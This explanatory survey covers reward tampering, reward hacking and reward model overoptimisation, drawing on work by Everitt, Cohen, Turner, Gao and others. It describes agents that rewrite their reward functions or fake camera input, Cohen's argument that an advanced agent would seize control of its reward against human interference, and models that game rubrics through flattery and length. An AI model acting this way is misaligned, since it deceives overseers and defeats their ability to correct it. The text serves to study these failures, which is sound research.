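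Another approach is to give the agent a reason to seek correction. An agent that tries to maximise the intended reward function, and treats the user's input as evidence about it, would go to the user as soon as possible and might even interrogate the user by force. Because it never observes the intended rewards, it can't check from experience whether it is interpreting the evidence correctly, so the designer has to supply the right interpretation in advance. In a related design, the agent acts on what the user would have said if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This avoids the problem of interpretation, but the agent may disregard a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case.

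### Tampering with the inputs

An agent that uses its current reward function can still feed it false information. In the version of the grid that Everitt and colleagues use for this problem, the agent can see four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view. It gets the most reward by filling the view with fakes and then going to the goal area. The reward function stays unchanged and correctly counts the diamonds in the image.

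An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see where it's going. If the reward function instead uses a separate camera, such as one fixed to the ceiling above a robot, the agent can block that camera without losing its own view.

One solution is a reward function that depends on the full history of actions and observations, and gives reward only while the agent follows a particular sequence, such as one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. This works in theory but is rarely practical, because a designer who knows the correct sequence could program it directly instead of training an agent.

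Hibbard's solution is more useful. It computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which the agent also uses for planning, instead of from the raw image. An agent that has just taped a fake diamond to its lens knows that the diamond is fake. In the grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later, so to predict accurately what it will see, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are.

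Everitt and colleagues also add conditions to this solution. Observations must sometimes reveal whether the task has progressed, or the agent's beliefs will contain no information about it. The reward function must also interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence that a diamond is real as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that still uses the old order will reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that assumes its present model will stay in use has no incentive to cause such a change, but the designer still has to deal with it.

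### Ten steps with a camera

An invented example makes it possible to compare these agents directly. A robot has ten steps and three plans:

- It can gather diamonds, and each step adds one real diamond and one point.
- It can spend two steps rewriting its reward function, which then pays five points a step whatever happens.
- It can spend one step putting a picture in front of the camera, which then shows three diamonds a step whatever the robot does.

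After rewriting the function or putting up the picture, the robot stands still, since it can't raise its score further. Each column below shows each plan's total under one scoring method.

| Plan | Reward received | Current function, applied to the camera image | Real diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the function | 8 × 5 = 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Put up the picture | 9 × 3 = 27 | 27 | 0 |

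A signal maximiser rewrites its reward function. An agent that applies its current reward function to the camera image does not, because the camera would then show an idle robot and no diamonds. Instead, it puts a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. An agent that scores its beliefs about real diamonds gathers diamonds, provided those beliefs are accurate.

The last agent doesn't need perfect beliefs. If it gave probability p to the pictured diamonds being real, the picture would be worth 27p, which exceeds 10 only when p is above 37%. A robot that made the picture itself is unlikely to be that confused. But if the picture showed 300 diamonds a step, a probability of 0.4% would be enough, so this type of agent becomes more fragile as the payoffs it can imagine grow.

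The agents' behaviour also depends on the length of the task. With only one step, all three gather, because neither way of cheating has time to bring a benefit. With two or three steps, the signal maximiser chooses the picture, and with four or more it rewrites the function. A robot can therefore look well behaved on short tasks and tamper on longer ones under the same reward specification.

### The outcome and the message

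The example assumes that the robot knows how its reward works. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. They conclude that such an agent can never tell whether its goal is the reward signal or what the signal represents.

Michael Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, which removes the problem of defining a good outcome. A camera films the screen, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Once the agent has a long record of actions and rewards, it can explain the record in at least two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number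 on the box, while in the proximal model it is the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, the two models make identical predictions. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The designer can't arrange the opposite result, because every reward passes through the channel that delivers it, so no reward can match the box while differing from what the channel delivers.

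One countermeasure is to show the agent some papers during training and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the proximal model can be amended to "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new record just as well. Such corrections make the proximal model more complicated, and he thinks it would be worth finding out whether enough of them could make the agent disregard it.

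An agent that has settled on the proximal model will try to keep a 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible. Cohen expects it to protect that state against anyone who might interfere, and to keep using resources for this even when the gains are minute. He says that if it could cut its risk of failing to get maximum reward for the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so. People want the same resources for other purposes, such as growing food.

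The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes testing hypotheses when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments are cheap.
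5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of its reward.
6. An agent that is sufficiently advanced will probably beat a less capable opponent, if winning is possible at all.

The first four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent will prefer the message to the outcome, but concluding that this would be a catastrophe also requires the last two.

Cohen gives exceptions to several of them. He has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, though he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it. The third assumption fails for a program that only plays chess. "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and people who run it, and a program that can only move pieces would struggle to test which is true. He thinks the assumption becomes plausible once an agent's work requires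 it to understand computers and cameras, because the proximal model then adds little complexity.

The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards. The robot with ten steps shows how this assumption and the third depend on each other. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its reward follows real diamonds or the camera image, and gives probability p to the camera. Putting up the picture costs a step. If the reward follows the camera, the robot collects 27 points. If it doesn't, the robot goes back to gathering and finishes with 9 instead of 10. The experiment is worth trying when

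27p + 9(1 − p) > 10

or when p is above 1/18, about 6%. With two steps, the threshold is 50%. With a thousand, it's about 0.05%. A designer who relies on the agent's initial bias towards the intended goal therefore needs a much stronger bias for agents that plan further ahead.

The interviewers challenge Cohen's fifth assumption by arguing that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that other AI systems might prevent a takeover. Cohen agrees that a takeover would be hard, but he doesn't trust other AI systems to stop it. If they too would seize control of their reward when they could, a more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He considers the sixth assumption fairly clear. He also concedes that agents as advanced as the argument requires might be another 80 years away, though he thinks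 this is unlikely.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner raises a broader objection, arguing that training may not produce an agent that wants reward at all. Cohen answers that an agent that believes its reward comes from winning at chess is the same as one that just wants to win at chess. Either way, he thinks, the agent would need a very strong initial bias towards that goal, and describing the agent by its beliefs about reward makes it easier to ask where the bias would come from.

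Everitt and Hutter propose a rule that is one way to avoid this problem. Before holding up a paper with a 1 on it, their agent would be sure of observing a 1 but unsure whether the resulting state was worth that much. Because these two beliefs differ, the rule forbids the experiment, and the agent never collects the evidence that would turn it towards the camera. The agent would never resolve the ambiguity, which seems acceptable. But the rule works only if the designer includes enough utility functions that assign no value to a covered camera among the agent's initial candidates.

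### Maximising an evaluation

A planner can also exploit an evaluation without tampering with any camera or reward program. Suppose a designer trains one part of a system to propose plans and another part, the grader, to predict how many diamonds each plan will produce. The first part searches for the plan with the highest grade. Turner argues that such a system aims for high grades rather than diamonds, and that a sufficiently thorough search will find plans on which the grader is badly wrong.

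The statistical core of the argument is the optimiser's curse. Suppose that every plan is worthless and that each evaluation contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best-rated of 10 plans will score about 1.5 on average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Searching more plans therefore increases the error in the top score. Turner expects much worse errors than these. An ideal planner considers every sequence of words a plan could contain, and if the grader is a simulated person, one of those sequences may confuse or manipulate that person into returning an enormous number.

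Turner illustrates the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about how his mother would evaluate his behaviour, according to his own model of her. At first they act alike. As they grow more intelligent, the second child discovers quirks in the way she judges things and starts to exploit them in his plans, which the first has no reason to do. Turner's objection is to agents whose only aim is a high evaluation, not to evaluating plans in general. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is not exploiting anything.

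He also observes that the difficulty hardly depends on the goal. A grader for diamonds seems about as easy to fool as a grader for human welfare, although diamonds are a far simpler goal. He takes this as a sign that the design is at fault, since one part of the system works to deceive another part that works to avoid deception. Making the grader more intelligent, or using several graders and looking for plans they agree on, does not remove that conflict.

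Critics doubt that anyone can avoid building systems that search for the highest-scoring plan. Some argue that people choose plans in roughly this way, by imagining options and acting on the one that feels best. Others worry that if the method works well, somebody will use it, and more cautious systems may lose to theirs. A compromise called quantilisation picks at random from the top few percent of a set of ordinary plans instead of taking the best one. It gives up some performance for safety and needs a trustworthy set of plans to start from.

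Alignment researcher Rohin Shah and others raise the more fundamental objection that an agent that holds its values directly runs the same risk if those values are slightly wrong. If the first child's idea of hard work gives a little too much weight to hours at a desk, a very capable version of him, searching widely for ways to work hard, might arrive at plans as strange as his brother's. His mother still wouldn't get what she wanted, even though nobody had fooled a grader.

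Turner replies that real agents consider only a few of the possible plans. They also avoid lines of thought that they expect to mislead them, because being misled would get them less of what they value. An agent that wants high evaluations has an incentive to seek out misleading thoughts if they raise its evaluations. His critics answer that people do mislead themselves, even though they too consider only a few plans, and that some join cults or invent ideologies after sincere reflection.

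Whether the reply succeeds depends on where the error lies. An agent that wants real diamonds may overrate a plan because it mistakes glass for diamonds. That is a mistake by the agent's own standard, so it has a reason to check its forecast and distrust plans that look too good. Turner's distinction holds in this case, since an agent that wanted only a high forecast would welcome the mistake. But if training has given the agent a concept of "diamond" that includes some kinds of glass, checking won't help, because the agent wants that glass too. More careful planning will lead it to collect more glass.

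## How does a learned reward model of outcome features fail under optimisation?

A reward model learns what a good result is from a limited number of human judgements. It may mistake some glass for diamond, or miss something the judges cared about but that never affected their choices. These errors do little harm while the policy's outputs resemble the ones people judged. But training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and the highest scores often come from the reward model's largest errors.

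### Features the reward leaves out

Suppose a designer wants a system to write answers that are accurate and clear. The system has 10 units of effort to divide between accuracy (a) and clarity (c), and the true value of an answer is √a + √c. An even split, (5, 5), is worth 4.47. If the reward measures only accuracy, the system chooses (10, 0), which is worth 3.16.

Training on this reward may look successful at first. If the system starts at (1, 9), its answers are worth 4. As effort moves into accuracy, their value rises to 4.47 at (5, 5), falls back to 4 at (9, 1) and ends at 3.16. The reward rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the reward can't tell when to stop.

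In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little further, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes, and score higher.

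This isn't always costly. If the true value were a + c, (10, 0) would be as good as (5, 5). Even in the original example the loss is only 29%, because clarity can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimisation can eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off, but this requires two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, since each further gain in accuracy is worth less than the clarity it costs.
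- At least one unmentioned attribute must have a very low minimum. An unclear answer may be merely useless, but a patient's health can get much worse than that.

The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. When the designers reward only revenue and engagement, total value rises briefly, levels off and then falls quickly. Whichever two attributes they reward, total value eventually falls below its starting point.

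The paper analyses two remedies. One is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain in reward is also a gain in value. If an answer starts with one unit of accuracy, four of clarity and five unused, this robot can raise accuracy to 6 and the value from 3 to 4.45. If all ten units are already in use, it cannot raise accuracy. The robot must also preserve attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

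The other remedy is to keep changing the reward so that it covers whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. At (1, 9) accuracy matters most, and at (5, 5) the two features matter equally, so the person should stop the robot. Changing the reward this way guarantees an improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their corrections. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state, at least in the model.

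### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when any imperfect reward, or proxy, is safe to optimise. Write J for the expected return of a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it and lowers the true reward. The accuracy reward is hackable because moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) does this.

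Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A reward that covers only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A reward that covers the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because a higher-scoring plan is never worth less to the owner.

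Even this reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores only 0.5 on average, but on average it gives the owner 1.5 clean rooms instead of one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

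They conclude that learned rewards may be better used as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. But they point out that their definition is conservative, because a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never move from one to the other.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition, which starts from a base policy, such as the system before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy prevents hacking in this weaker sense. This is useful, but it guarantees only that the optimised system will be no worse than the base policy.

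### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people because human judgements would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

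They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

for best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

for reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from their original values. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain reaches 1.25 at d = 2.5 and falls to 0.8 by d = 4, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

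The simplest kind of random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, as in the optimiser's curse, higher proxy scores would overstate quality but still mean higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise also contributes.

Larger proxy models and more training data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

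Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on the comparisons themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits their results. Correcting for response length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

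In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra preference data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score it could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

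Their theory explains why progress is so slow. Comparisons provide information only about the responses they include, and the best of a large number of random responses is only slightly better than the best of a smaller number. This leads to an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread in the quality of responses, K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, and it may exploit the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise designers to increase K in line with log M.

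The exact curve is less certain than this advice suggests. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, almost as much as the 99.2% explained by √(log M). Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, so the evidence that returns diminish sharply is much stronger. The experiment also used labels from a model instead of people, and it selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

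Other remedies have also had limited success. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining several reward models, or giving low scores to responses whose reward is uncertain, can reduce overoptimisation. But too much caution can limit performance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard method of preparing for the worst case reached a lower peak gold score than PPO, a common training algorithm, reached alone.

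The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. It also reports that reward models that reason before giving a score do consistently better than others on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a policy against them. A good validation score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will withstand optimisation.

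### What else reward models learn

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it can inherit that model's preferences. In earlier work, Brian Christian and others compared how reward models scored one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One based on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" higher, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

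Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models with 54 prompts of this kind. When the prompts asked about good things, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five words about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based model. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction tuning.

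The researchers trained their own reward models from both families, using identical settings and varying the source and amount of preference data, and found the difference "surprisingly durable". A developer who chooses a base model therefore also chooses part of the reward, including values that none of the judges expressed. Scores for single words are only indirect evidence about longer answers, but longer answers give a policy more ways to satisfy the same preferences.

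The way a reward model calculates its score can also make it sensitive to wording. An explicit reward model uses the small extra layer described earlier, while an implicit one calculates the score from the response's probability:

r = β·log(π(response) / π_ref(response))

Here π is the model after preference training, π_ref is the model before it, and β is a fixed scale. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types on the same data, starting from the same six language models. The implicit models relied more on the particular words in a response and ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately. When the implicit score of one response rises, the score of another with the same meaning may stay the same or even fall.

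A rival explanation is that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must also learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that requires finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. Implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than explicit models, but never produced a correct route. Using an explicit model is a partial remedy for sensitivity to wording, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

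Reward models may also favour long answers, confident language or agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found such biases even in state-of-the-art reward models and reduced some of them. It also warns that a reward model may favour the writing style of its base model, which would inflate the scores of a policy from the same model family.

Correcting a reward model's biases one at a time can shift the problem to other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty for length redirects optimisation pressure towards other features that correlate with quality in the training data. These are most likely to be flattery and expressions of confidence. A designer might see answers get shorter and conclude that the correction worked, even as the answers become less honest.

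### Confusing reward with value

People often choose something because of what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is how good it is in itself, while its value also includes the rewards likely to follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that confusing reward with value can lead to very bad behaviour.

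In a simple example, a traveller saves up at home, waits one step in an airport queue, spends one step on holiday and then returns home. The reward is 0 for each step at home, −1 for the step in the queue and 1,000 for the step on holiday. At each step at home, the traveller has a 1% chance of being able to leave. A full cycle therefore takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step.

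Because people choose to go to the airport, a reward model assigns the queue there a reward of 50. Under the learned reward, travelling as before earns an average of 10.3 per step, but staying in the queue forever earns 50 per step. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore never leaves the airport. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The example follows a three-state problem that Marklund and colleagues analyse. They define a learned reward as conflating reward and value if, apart from changes of scale and zero point, it equals

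(1 − β)·reward + β·value

for some β above zero. They prove that even a small fixed amount of conflation leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the wait before the next one is long enough. They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. The holiday is one example.
- Other states have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often. The airport queue is one example, since the traveller can stay there.

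Ordinary preference learning can produce this error. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people compare clips by adding up the rewards within each clip. If people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards, the model may attribute those later rewards to the clip's final state. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals value plus a constant even with unlimited data, so collecting more of these comparisons doesn't help.

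Rewarding a means to an end can be useful. The penalty for thirst helped the hungry agent because the researchers had tested thousands of reward functions to find one that increased eating. A reward model isn't tested against the final goal in this way. The obvious remedy is to model people's expectations about the future separately from what they enjoy now. Marklund and colleagues think future systems might do this, but that perfect separation may be too difficult. Their theorem covers only the three-state problem, and they say their exact definition of conflation probably won't hold in real settings.

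### Rubrics

Writing a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, is one way to make the intended features explicit again. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 0.8.

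Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the verifiers against three more capable judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited the model with meeting and calculated the share that all three judges rejected.

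With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Most mistakes were simple. A verifier might give credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, infer a claim that wasn't in the answer, or accept a discussion of the right general topic in place of the specific point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions.

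A better verifier helps, but it can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. After medical training with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

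The trained model had done much the same as the system that put all its effort into accuracy. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Longer answers with more claims met more of the criteria, and the number of false claims rose as well. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation. They trained only one model for each combination of settings, and their judges were also language models, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

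The strong verifier more than halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 on scientific ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training. They measured how much including the rubric in the prompt changed the probabilities of the model's responses. This change was smallest within 100 training steps of when the judges' rubric scores peaked. By contrast, the weak verifier's scores kept rising until about the end of training. But stopping at the right time doesn't add missing criteria to the rubric, and the researchers suggest testing rubrics with more penalties or with criteria that change during training.

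*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that exploit rubrics through flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length. It introduces a testbed that gives the verifier known biases so that researchers can study how these exploits arise. It also introduces a system for detecting the exploits, which can help a designer see what to change in the reward but doesn't fix the reward itself.

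*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a policy can't rely on a fixed template. It scores all of the policy's attempts at a question on the same remaining criteria, so that they can be compared fairly. This could reduce the reward from exploits that depend on a few easy criteria. However, it can't make up for criteria that the rubric never included. If the rubric has no penalty for false or irrelevant claims, dropout won't add one.

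### Grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose instead that rewards be based on measurable consequences. A fitness assistant's reward could depend on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor's on exam results. They argue that a person who judges an answer before anyone has tried it can reward only what already looks good to them, which prevents the system from discovering better ideas.

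No single measurement captures what the user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest using the user's feedback to train a neural network that selects and combines measurements. If the fitness assistant increased its user's step count but left them exhausted, the user could complain, and the network would give less weight to steps. A small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of learning from the environment. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which a person keeps updating the reward as different attributes become important.

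Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, objects that this leaves the main alignment problem unsolved. If reward ultimately depends on good feedback, a capable system has a reason to deceive or manipulate the user to get that feedback. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice a harmful goal and correct the reward before it does serious damage. But a system that understood this could hide whatever would worry them, just as the rock-collecting agent avoided the user who would have corrected it. Byrnes is more interested in rewards that depend on a system's thoughts as well as its behaviour.

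The objection matters most for systems that can predict and influence their users, but much simpler systems already exploit signals from the environment. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small grid tasks. Each task had a reward the model could observe and a hidden score that measured what the designer wanted. In a boat race, the observed reward came from crossing tiles marked with arrows, while the hidden score measured progress around the track. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, and continued even after its reasoning described this.

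Part of this failure may be due to the prompts, which didn't explain the task. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of an estimated maximum of about 45. A version of the same model that reasoned before acting did even better, scoring 48 without any instructions, slightly above that estimate.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters further on the observed reward, the gap between the observed and hidden scores widened. The models were already good enough to quickly find a strategy that scored well on the observed reward, so they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Encouraging them to explore, or giving them more precise credit for individual actions, didn't solve the problem. But nobody changed the reward during training in response to what the models did, so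 the experiments don't test the user feedback that Silver and Sutton rely on to correct such mistakes.

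## What happens when a model's own grade or confidence is its reward?

Rubrics, fitness trackers and reward models trained on human comparisons all bring in information from outside the learning system, and that information is often expensive. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewarding correct mathematics requires expert solutions, and rewarding correct code requires test suites and somewhere to run them. Many useful requests, such as explaining a contract to someone who isn't a lawyer, have no answer key. If models come to solve problems that people can't, nobody will be able to write a key for those either.

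Developers therefore try to get the reward from the model itself. They rely on the fact that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) call this a generation-verification gap in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* If a model can pick out the best of its own attempts, training it to produce more like them should improve it without outside help.

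### Four rewards that a model can give itself

The simplest is the self-assigned grade, R = g, which the model gives when a second prompt asks it to mark its answer.

The model can also judge its own outputs to make training pairs. It writes several answers to one prompt and scores each according to written instructions. Software pairs the best-scoring answer with the worst, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. The updated model then writes and judges the next batch. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example. If the model gives every answer full marks, there is no winner and so no pair to train on. But a bias in its judging, such as a preference for long answers, carries over into the training data.

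With a majority vote, the model answers the same question many times, and each response earns

R = 1 if its final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0

If five of eight responses end in "12", two in "15" and one in "9", the five earn 1 and the other three earn nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the probability that more than half of N independent responses are correct, when each is correct with probability p:

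P = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over every k above N/2

If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the correct answer wins a majority vote about 75% of the time with 11 responses and 98% with 101. If the model gets it right only 40% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, the correct answer wins about 25% of the time with 11 responses and 2% with 101. Adding votes therefore makes the result more certain without necessarily making it more accurate.

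The remaining option is to reward confidence. At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Researchers have used several measures of how concentrated these probabilities are:

- Self-certainty: R = the average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π)
- Token-level entropy: R = −(the average over tokens of H(π))
- Trajectory-level entropy: R = (1/n) · log π(response)
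- Probability: R = π(response)

U gives every token the same probability, n is the length of the response, and H is entropy, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 25%, its self-certainty is 0 and its token-level entropy reward is −1.39. If it gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, these rise to 2.08 and −0.17, whether or not the favoured token is right.

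### Marking its own work

Africa and Ting prove that, under certain assumptions, a freely chosen grade always beats honest work. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action that earns the full reward, such as writing down a 1, is available in every state. Actions that affect the reward only through the task earn at most r_task on average, which is below 1 because the model's work isn't perfect. A model that takes the full reward at every step has a return of

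1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If it does honest work for one step and takes the full reward from then on, its return is at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r_task, which is positive for any discount factor γ. If γ = 0.9 and honest work earns r_task = 0.7, the returns are 10 and 9.7.

Good answers are still possible under the lemma, but training stops favouring them over bad ones, because an excellent summary with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as gibberish with a grade of 1.

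To test this, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

- Control: the reward is an external score for the answer, and the model doesn't grade itself.
- Honest: the model grades its answer, but the reward is still the external score.
- Self-grade: the model's grade is the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The algorithm adjusted the probabilities of both the answer and the grade, so a high grade directly made high grades more likely.

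On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the self-grade condition, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, accuracy reached about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the reward did not depend on the grade. On film reviews, self-grading produced inflation of only about 0.20. In the honest condition, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

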